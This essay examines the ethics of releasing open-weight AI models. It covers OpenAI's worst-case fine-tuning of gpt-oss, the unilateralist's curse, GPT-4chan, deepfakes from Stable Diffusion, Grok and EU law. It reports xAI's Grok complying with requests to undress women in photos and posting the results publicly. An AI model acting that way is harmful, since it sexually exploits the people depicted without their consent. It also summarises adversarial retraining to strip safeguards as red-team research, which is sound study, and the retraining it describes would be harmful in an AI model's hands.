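In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a strong open-weight model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that DeepSeek had reduced his company's lead and that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, according to Fortune (2025).

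Altman's remark could mean that OpenAI had treated people badly by keeping its models closed, or that it had chosen a losing strategy. Only the first is a moral judgment, and the timing makes the second at least as likely. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, gave Fortune a commercial explanation. He thought value was moving from models to the systems that businesses build around them, and that an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

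Altman and Sutskever could both be right if developers should publish models below some level of danger and withhold those above it. But OpenAI's record does not fit this rule well. It published no language model's weights between GPT-2 and August 2025, although by then anyone could download models much stronger than GPT-3. Commercial interest explains that gap better than danger does. It also fits Goldman's (2025) observation in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI still kept its most valuable intellectual property private in the eventual release.

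OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for safety reasons. In July 2025 Altman said that more tests were necessary, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. On 5 August the company published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence with few restrictions. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger one as nearly equal at reasoning to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

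### OpenAI's study of the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to the risk, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore asked how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker trained it further. They assumed that the attacker had expert knowledge and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Taking the attacker's role, they trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

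They compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk, to assess the absolute danger of gpt-oss. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the versions with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This comparison assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which is how much it would add to what people could already download.

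- **Biology, against o3.** The retrained model did worse than o3 on every one of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it was a single point ahead. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two did about equally well on average.
- **Biology, against open-weight models.** The retrained model was generally the strongest, and it beat DeepSeek's model by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. But on most of OpenAI's tests, some existing open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining.
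- **Hacking.** Every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in either area. The results contributed to the decision to publish.

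The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and apart from SecureBio's tests, OpenAI was judging its own product. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in the model's training data, but this made no clear difference to its scores. That is discouraging for other developers, although removing such material more thoroughly might still work.

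Wallace and colleagues also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say that its release added very little risk, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit on how dangerous a model may be, whatever others have published.

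In both 2019 and 2025, OpenAI named the harms it was worried about, looked for them before it published, and had some idea of what would lead it not to publish. People do this when they think they could get a decision wrong. OpenAI may also have had commercial motives, and good motives would not have made its conclusions correct. The harms it tested for would fall on the same third parties whichever company published the model. This counts against a relativist who could reply that OpenAI was only following its own values, and that a developer with other values need not test anything.

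### The unilateralist's curse

A developer that tests its model carefully can prevent harm only if others do not publish a similar model. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated the model in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI.

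Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why such situations tend to go badly even when everyone means well. Suppose that N developers could each publish a certain kind of model, and that publishing it has a true value V to the world, which nobody knows. Each developer's estimate of V includes a random error, and each publishes if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that a developer's error is no greater than x. If publishing is actually harmful, so that V is negative, a developer wrongly judges it beneficial with probability

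p = 1 − F(−V).

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For example, suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful release safe. The chance of a harmful release rises from 10% with one developer to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, with ten, and to about 88% with twenty. This happens even if no developer is greedy, careless or biased towards openness, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

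Bostrom and colleagues suggested three kinds of remedy. Developers could share their evidence before anyone acts. They could also set a higher bar for publishing, by asking what they should believe if they were the only one who thought it was a good idea. In one worked example with four developers, each should publish only if its estimate of the value of publishing is at least one standard deviation of the error above zero. Or developers could keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act, for instance by majority vote. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 6,800.

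This is a serious problem for the view that developers are entitled to choose open or closed release as they prefer. If each developer does what it thinks best and owes nobody an explanation, there will be too many harmful releases even if they are all conscientious. A developer that wants to do good therefore has a reason to find out why others are holding back.

The 65% figure is correct only if the developers' errors are independent. Real developers' errors are not, because developers read the same research, use similar tests and may miss the same danger. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that at least one of ten would publish a harmful model would be 10%, the same as for a single developer. A vote would not reduce that chance, because all ten would be wrong together. The true figure for ten real developers is probably between 10% and 65%.

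The same reasoning can support too much caution. If a release needs everyone's consent, a single pessimist can block it. Ten developers who each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a beneficial release harmful would block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss such cases and the objection that dissidents have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. They also accept that deferring to the group could make matters worse if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further.

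Those other pressures matter for AI. A company that earns money from access to its model has a strong reason to keep the weights private, so developers as a whole may not publish too much. The curse is most worrying for models that could do great and irreversible harm, because one developer publishing the weights is enough to make that harm possible, and nobody can take them back.

A vote among developers would also leave out most of the people with something at stake. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be morally better to count the views of everyone affected. In their example, two of the three agents who could carry out a plan favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect believe it would do more harm than good.

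### Community norms and GPT-4chan

In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, four Stanford researchers (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers should not each set their release policy independently. One developer could do great harm by releasing an unsafe model, and developers who worked alone would each have to discover the same dangers. Competition also gave developers a reason to move fast and spend too little on safety. The researchers thought the field first needed a good way to decide on release policies, so they did not try to say which policy was best.

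They proposed a review board with members from universities, industry and civil society. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share, and outside researchers would apply, saying what they wanted to study, what access they needed and how they would manage the risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess each application. The board would make a recommendation and the developer would make the final decision, but others would know if the developer went against the board's advice. Norms would develop gradually from these decisions, as case law does.

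The proposal would have made developers give reasons for their release decisions but left the decisions to them. It would have done little about the unilateralist's curse, because it covered only researchers' access, and developers could ignore the board or never join. Its main penalty was disapproval from others in the field.

An example of such disapproval came within weeks. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about GPT-4chan. He had trained GPT-J, an existing open-weight model, on 134.5 million posts from a message board notorious for racism and other abuse (Mellor, 2022, *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*). He then let bots running the model post on the same board without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, according to the online AI magazine The Gradient (2022).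 Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where people downloaded it over 1,400 times before the site disabled access. By then others had posted copies elsewhere.

Hundreds of researchers signed a statement by Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two of the four Stanford researchers, condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model. They accepted that someone might reasonably train a model on hateful text, for example to learn to detect it, but saw no reasonable case for deploying this one on the board. The signatories included Joelle Pineau, a managing director at Meta AI, and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research. Pineau and Brundage agreed that the deployment was wrong even though their employers had very different policies on open release at the time. Harman's relativism requires the disagreement between open and closed developers to go "all the way down", and their agreement is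 some evidence that it does not. The evidence is limited because the statement was about the bots, not about whether Kilcher should have published the weights.

Kilcher called the project a prank. He told The Verge that users of that board expect bots and foul language, and that the posts had affected them very little. When people objected to the model's publication, he replied that nobody had shown him a concrete case of harm, or even a likely harm that existing models such as GPT-2 could not also cause. He had not released the code for the bots, and he said the model could be useful for research.

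Most of this is an argument about marginal risk. Kilcher defended publishing the model by saying that it made no significant difference, a claim other people could check, rather than by saying that it was simply his choice. The Gradient disputed the claim, arguing that GPT-J would need further training to produce such abuse reliably, whereas GPT-4chan was ready to use and so saved work for anyone who wanted to harass people. The lack of documented harm was also weak evidence only days after the release.

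The Gradient accepted that the model might help researchers who study hate speech. It also noted that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face beforehand, and that the site could not yet restrict who downloaded a model. But Kilcher could have waited, or shared the model himself with researchers who asked for it, as he had offered to do with the logs of the bots' conversations.

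## Open image generators and sexual deepfakes

Nobody had measured the harm from GPT-4chan when people argued about its release. Open image generators have now been available for more than four years, long enough for researchers to measure some of the harm that followed. A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image or video of an identifiable person. Many deepfakes show women naked or in sexual acts without their consent, and some show children. According to the neutrality version of the preference claim, only the people who make these images are to blame, not the developers who published the software. Some developers of deepfake software hold this view.

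### How contributors to a deepfake project saw their responsibility

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, interviewed eleven men, mostly from the United States and Europe, who worked on or used an open-source program for swapping faces in videos. Some wrote code, some moderated the project's forums, and some made deepfakes as a hobby or for a living. The researchers chose this project because its leaders had publicly condemned non-consensual pornography, so its contributors had probably thought about misuse more than most people who write such software. Eleven interviews are also too few to show how common their views are.

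Many of them thought the project's licence left them powerless. The project used the GPL, which lets anyone run the program for any purpose, the first of Stallman's four freedoms. The Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence term that forbids using software for torture, partly because it thinks nobody could enforce it, according to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022). One leader of the deepfake project complained that he had very limited control over users, although he had helped choose the licence.

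The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornography but decided against it, because anyone could delete it from the source code and users might move to a copy of the project whose managers did not discourage pornography at all. These worries are reasonable, but they do not show that a filter would be useless. One participant pointed out that people who want to make such pornography care about the result and little about how the software works. He thought a built-in restriction would stop many of them, even though a very good programmer could remove it.

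Participants also thought that deepfakes would spread whatever they did. One leader, discussing a likely attempt to influence an election with the project's software, said that those responsible would otherwise have used another program. This argument is about marginal risk, and contributors to every rival program could also make it.

Others argued directly that the program was neutral. One said that nobody blames the makers of paint and canvas for an offensive painting, and several compared the program to Photoshop. One of them admitted that face-swapping could do more harm than Photoshop but still wanted to leave its use to each person's conscience.

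In practice, the leaders accepted some responsibility. They refused to help anyone who wanted to make pornography and banned people who asked. But one of them sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the reports he received when the program crashed. He told the researchers that he tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the software.

The leaders also cared about the project's reputation. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put its page behind a login. One leader said the public statement against misuse was a response to this. Pressure on a tool's suppliers can evidently change what they do, though the study did not measure whether the pressure reduced pornography.

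### Handing responsibility along the chain

Most AI products contain parts made by many different people. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about the harm their work might do. Programmers usually divide large systems into modules, so that someone can use a module without knowing how it works inside. Widder and Nafus found that this habit also affected how the engineers thought about responsibility. The engineers readily acknowledged possible harms but thought that someone else, earlier or later in the supply chain, should deal with them.

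Engineers who made general-purpose parts were especially likely to call technology neutral. One compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer might use it to make gun barrels, but the engineer didn't make the gun and did not know how he could prevent the harm. Another engineer built machine translation demos from parts other people had written. He did not take full responsibility for those parts, and he thought the client who deployed the finished service was responsible for any bias in it. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he saw as facts about how the work was organised, rather than making excuses.

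With open image generators, too, several parties can contribute to a sexual deepfake. A company trains the general model, a hobbyist adapts it to draw a particular actress, a website hosts the adapted version, and someone downloads it and makes a pornographic picture. The company can say that it did not adapt the model, the hobbyist that the example pictures were decent, and the website that it never saw the final picture. All of this may be true, but each of the three could have made the picture harder to produce, even though the others could have done so too.

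The actress may struggle to find anyone who will put things right. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another. Few of them keep good records, so it is also hard to trace where a failure occurred or who can correct it.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, Stability AI and its research partners released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. The model could run on an ordinary gaming computer. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that it released its models openly to promote access for all and to let developers build new applications.

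Someone had already leaked the weights on the message board 4chan, where people were soon sharing generated pictures of naked celebrities. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" and said the company was working with ethicists on a responsible release, according to a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) quoted. The official package included a Safety Classifier meant to detect and block offensive pictures, but users could turn it off.

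Stability AI placed much of the responsibility on users. The licence emphasised their ethical and legal duties, according to Cujobay's *Stable Diffusion AI Goes Public* (2022). Mostaque told The Verge that it was up to people whether they used the technology ethically, morally and legally.

Three months later the company changed the model itself. Version 2 made it harder to produce sexual pictures or pictures of celebrities (Fortune, 2022). Mostaque told users that the company had to choose between preventing pictures of children and preventing pornography. A model that has learned to produce both can combine them, so the company removed sexual material from the training data. Some users complained.

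Mostaque's explanation fits badly with the view that only users are responsible, because he recognised that what people could easily make depended on what the company had put into the training data. But the correction did not affect people who already had, or preferred, an older version. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reported that people were still downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

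### Counting deepfake models and images

Sexual deepfakes existed before Stable Diffusion. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfakes, found in 2019 that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it showing women. Open image generators made deepfakes much cheaper and easier to produce. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which means training a small add-on while leaving the original model unchanged. Hawkins and colleagues cite tutorials and model descriptions in which making an add-on for a particular person takes as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer.

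Hawkins and colleagues first collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. They found 34,439, which people had downloaded about 14.9 million times since November 2022. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400 more. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then examined 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from each version's name and description whether it was made to depict an identifiable person. About 2,080 were, or 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Of these 2,080, 96% depicted women.

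These are counts of models rather than pictures, and not every picture from a celebrity model is sexual. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", and fewer than 1% had the tag "nude" or "nsfw". The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what a model was for. Hawkins and colleagues found that the ban covered pictures on the website but not what a model could produce, so a model could stay up if its sample pictures weren't sexual. The study also missed models that people shared privately.

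Websites that host models can prevent a good deal of misuse by enforcing their rules. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to make photorealistic pictures of children, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material. But users can move banned models to other sites. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in July 2025 that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

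The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated pictures and videos of such abuse in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). If the two counts use the same method, the number of still pictures fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI-generated videos were in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

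The IWF's totals depend on where its analysts look and what people report, so they are not estimates of how much material exists. They also don't show how much of it came from open-weight models. The foundation warned in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make pictures offline, where nobody could detect them. This makes it hard to work out what share of the material open release is responsible for.

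### What the people depicted can do

Widder and colleagues cite research in which victims of deepfake pornography suffered anxiety and illness or lost their jobs. Children can use Report Remove, a British service that the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, to get sexual images of themselves taken off the internet. In the first half of 2026 the service received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not have involved AI.

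Adults can ask a website to delete an image, and in the United States the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to do so within 48 hours. A victim can also sue or go to the police if she can find out who made the picture. These remedies don't delete the copies on other people's computers, stop someone from making a new picture with the same model, or give her a say before a stranger trains a model on her photographs.

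### Whether an image generator is neutral

The best-known argument against Pitt's view that objects contain no values is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), which long predates Pitt's article. Robert Moses, a powerful official, built bridges over Long Island's parkways that were too low for buses to pass under. Winner argued that this kept poor and Black people, who depended on buses, away from a public beach. Historians have disputed parts of the story, but a low bridge keeps buses out regardless of what today's drivers think of buses.

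Pitt can answer that the prejudice was Moses's and that the bridge is only concrete. Miller would reply that an observer can measure the bridge and see whom it excludes. Similarly, an observer can examine an image generator's training data and test which pictures the model makes readily, makes badly or refuses to make.

These tests give different results for different products. A general image generator has many uses, so it resembles Pitt's knife fairly closely. An add-on trained on 20 photographs of one woman has hardly any use except to make images of her. An app that advertises that it can undress people in photographs has a single purpose, which its designer chose. The neutrality version is therefore most plausible for the companies that develop general image generators and least plausible for the sellers of undressing apps.

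How people use even a general model depends partly on its developer's choices. When Stability AI removed sexual pictures from the training data, it made some uses harder and left others as easy as before.

### When a supplier shares the blame

Even if objects are neutral, the people who supply them may not be blameless. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin asked how much blame a person deserves for contributing to somebody else's wrong. Their answer depends on four main factors:

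- how bad the wrong is;
- how responsible the helper is for helping, which depends on whether the help was voluntary and on what the helper knew or should have known;
- how much the help contributes to the wrong;
- whether the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Roughly, Lepora and Goodin calculate a helper's blame by multiplying the badness of the wrong, the helper's responsibility and the helper's contribution, then adding something if the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. On this account, a helper can deserve blame even for a wrong they hate, but deserves none if they could not have foreseen it.

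The wrong is serious, and where the victims are children it is among the worst crimes. Stability AI also acted voluntarily and could foresee the misuse. Deeptrace had published its figures three years earlier, and the leak on 4chan showed what some people would do with this model. The company did not know which users would misuse the model, but a supplier can be responsible for a risk without knowing who they are. The deepfake project's leader knew more, since he had seen signs of particular cases in the crash reports.

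It is harder to judge how much Stability AI contributed. A general model supplies nearly all of the ability to draw a realistic body, and few hobbyists could afford to train one. But several other people must freely choose to act before anyone is hurt, and Lepora and Goodin give less importance to distant help and more to help that cannot be undone. Publishing a model's weights is a clear example of help that cannot be undone.

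Participants in Widder's study would add that somebody else would have released such a model anyway. Lepora and Goodin do not think this removes all blame. An act can count as contributing to a wrong that would have happened without it, as long as the act might have been essential in some plausible course of events. Otherwise, two people who each hand a murderer a gun would both be innocent, because either gun would have been enough.

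Stability AI and the leaders of the deepfake project did not share the purpose of the people who made abusive pictures, but some of the people who uploaded models to Civitai probably did. One uploader wrote, in describing a model of a pornographic actress, that the training data was sexual and so the pictures mostly would be too. Stability AI still deserves some blame, but much less than such an uploader and far less than the people who make and share the abusive pictures.

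Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be right overall. They discuss aid workers in the refugee camps outside Rwanda, where the perpetrators of the genocide controlled much of the food supply. The aid helped the killers, but many innocent refugees would have died if the workers had left. Stability AI can likewise point to the artists, designers and teachers who use its model for free. About nine in ten of the Stable Diffusion versions that Hawkins and colleagues labelled were neither deepfake models nor openly sexual.

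This is a good reason for publishing an image generator, but a weaker one for publishing a generator with pornography in its training data, since the company found within three months that it could leave the pornography out. A defender of the first version could say that the company had to learn this by experience, or that the complaints about version 2 show that the change had drawbacks. Either way, the defender accepts that the release needs a justification, which contradicts the neutrality version.

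### Grok and the harm from a closed service

A developer can enable sexual deepfakes on a huge scale without publishing any weights. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a closed model that people can use on the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted, for instance by putting them in tiny bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly, where the woman and people she knew could see it.

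The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the pictures Grok made over eleven days. It estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is not comparable with the IWF's count, because it includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, many of which would be legal, and does not separate out pictures of real people who had not consented.

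Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This repeats the neutrality argument, which is less convincing here than it was for Stable Diffusion because xAI's own computers made every picture when a user asked for it, and xAI could have refused. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, xAI's contribution was closer to the harm and easier to stop.

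In January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users and then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get some sexualised images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

The two cases differ most in what anyone could do afterwards.

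| Aim | Stable Diffusion | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new abusive pictures | Publish a cleaner version and hope that people switch to it | Block such requests for every user at once |
| Find the people responsible | No record of pictures that people make at home | xAI can search its accounts and logs |
| Put pressure on the supplier | The company may change its next model, but the old weights stay in circulation | If the company gives in, the whole service changes |
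| Remove existing pictures | Ask each website that shows them | Delete them from X, though not from computers where people have saved them |

Closed release is better on most of these points, but only if the developer uses its control. xAI could have prevented most of the harm with a filter that other companies already used, but it acted only after a public outcry. Keeping the weights private did not help the people whose pictures appeared on X. Closed release therefore does not by itself justify a developer's conduct, and it leaves the developer with fewer excuses for failing to prevent harm.

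### Policing the use instead of the release

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that society should rely mostly on defences outside the model to prevent misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they point out that whether a request is harmful usually depends on context that is not available to the model. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They would put more effort into defences where harm occurs, such as email filters and social media platforms, because attackers can find some way to get capable models.

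Part of this argument applies well to deepfakes. A model cannot detect whether the woman in a photograph has consented, and making open models less capable would also hinder artists who do nothing wrong. Interventions can target app stores, payment companies and websites that host deepfake models, without restricting general models.

But here, making the picture does some of the harm before anyone shares it. An email filter can still protect the victim after a model has written the email. A sexual picture of a child is already illegal when it appears on the offender's screen, and the owner of a home computer can remove any filter on it. Police would also have to find a very large number of anonymous users, whereas only a few companies train the general models. Someone who wants to regulate how models are used therefore still has a reason to ask those companies to take cheap precautions.

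### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has combined the two approaches. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends its AI Act, bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. A supplier breaks the law if it intends its system for this purpose, as the makers of "nudification" apps do. It also breaks the law if all of the following are true:

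- such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
- users can get them without "significant technical modification";
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse.

These conditions could apply to a service like Grok. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

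The law also bans using a system to make such images. But the AI Act's rules for users do not cover people acting privately rather than for work. A man who makes deepfakes of a neighbour at home is therefore subject to national criminal law, while the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the software. European lawmakers have thus rejected the idea that responsibility for misuse passes entirely to the user.

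It is less clear how the ban applies to open weights. The lawmakers' explanatory notes, published as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, list several acceptable precautions, including cleaning the training data, which a developer can do before it publishes the weights. If people get around the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The notes suggest that companies that still control their systems through a website could also track and report misuse. It is uncertain whether 15 minutes of training on 20 photographs counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, the developer of a general model probably does not violate the ban as long as the model makes no banned images before someone retrains it.

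Enforcement has barely begun. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to be gone. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. These companies can cut a website off from many of its customers even if its owners are outside Europe, but they can't stop someone from using an image generator and an add-on for a particular woman's face that are already downloaded.

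## Stated philosophy and commercial interest at Meta and DeepSeek

Stability AI told Congress that it published its models to give everyone access. The leaders of Meta and DeepSeek have explained their releases at much greater length, and have presented openness as a matter of principle or culture. This makes Meta and DeepSeek the large developers most likely to have chosen open release because of their philosophy. But their leaders also gave business reasons, and Meta has changed its policy several times.

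### Meta's changes of policy

When Meta announced its language model Llama in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers and officials, who had to apply for them. Somebody leaked the weights a week later, and Meta at first tried to have the copies removed. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download (Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 letter that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and make the world "more prosperous and safer", according to TIME. He traced his commitment to Meta's long struggle with Apple, which restricts what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a share of its revenue. If Meta's models became the industry standard, no other company could do the same to Meta in AI. The letter also had a political use, because lawmakers in California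 and Washington were considering limits on what companies could publish.

The Llama licence protected Meta's interests too. Since Llama 2, any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model has needed separate permission, which Meta may refuse. This requirement mainly stops Meta's largest competitors from using its work for free. It does nothing to prevent dangerous uses such as fraud, because the people responsible would have far fewer users.

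On safety, Zuckerberg argued that outsiders could find and fix accidental flaws in an open model, and that governments and companies could use their greater computing power to stop criminals who had the same models. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that attackers need to get lucky only once, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, added that some of the large actors are authoritarian states. Zuckerberg's argument about computing power is most plausible for threats such as spam, where defenders can run similar tools on more machines, but that advantage does not help a woman whose neighbour makes a sexual deepfake of her at home.

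In July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, about AI that surpasses human abilities. He expected such AI to raise new safety concerns, and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, without publishing its weights. In July it released Muse Spark 1.1 and an API for outside developers. In August it openly released a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

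Meta therefore now decides model by model. Caution and a wish to charge for access would each explain why it kept the first Muse models closed. The October release also made commercial sense. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta could become the leading American developer of open models with a single release.

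### Liang Wenfeng's reasons for publishing DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best-known description of openness as a matter of culture in a 2024 interview. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates him as calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Fortune (2025) translated the remark as "cultural, not just commercial", which suggests a larger commercial motive. In both versions, he also mentioned the business benefit that openness helps a company attract people.

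Liang also thought secrecy offered little protection, because competitors would catch up with a closed company anyway. He told the interviewer that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that could keep innovating. "We will not change to closed source," he said. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was funding DeepSeek at the time, and he had no plans to raise money elsewhere.

GZERO Media reported that Liang was reluctant to accept any investment that might change DeepSeek's open-source policy. He accepted outside investment in 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself and 10 billion from the internet company Tencent. An article translated by Sinocism (2026) describes this as a break with his principle of no fundraising, no stock market listing and no commercialisation.

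Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026. Liang has not confirmed them, and their figures are uncertain. But DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread online (Fan and Li, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, 2026), which suggests that the company took the leak seriously.

DeepSeek gives its models away but charges for running them, and the free models can serve as advertising for the paid service. It publishes them under the MIT licence, so a business that runs one on its own computers owes DeepSeek nothing. But running a large model takes expensive hardware and skilled engineers, and many businesses would rather send their requests to DeepSeek and pay for what they use. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that many Chinese companies and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their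 internal systems in 2025, and that some of the companies apparently became lasting customers.

Liang said he expected a few hundred million dollars from business customers in 2026, according to the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling API access, because "at bottom we are a company". The Information reported that DeepSeek had annualised revenue of at least $400 million.

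According to kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a blog post based on a machine translation of the full transcript, DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new chips pay for themselves in ten months. Chips that lasted five years would then earn back their cost six times. When an investor suggested that this was too profitable, Liang agreed that he could still cut prices. He also said that open source and low prices give employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together.

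Liang probably believes in openness and also profits from it. He has put a great deal of his own money into DeepSeek, and the company was still publishing new weights in October 2026, after taking outside investment, as Brand and Lambert noted in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). The blogger at kuber.studio mostly believed him, but pointed out that talk of restraint appeals to investors, and that restraint is easier when export controls already limit how many chips a company can buy.

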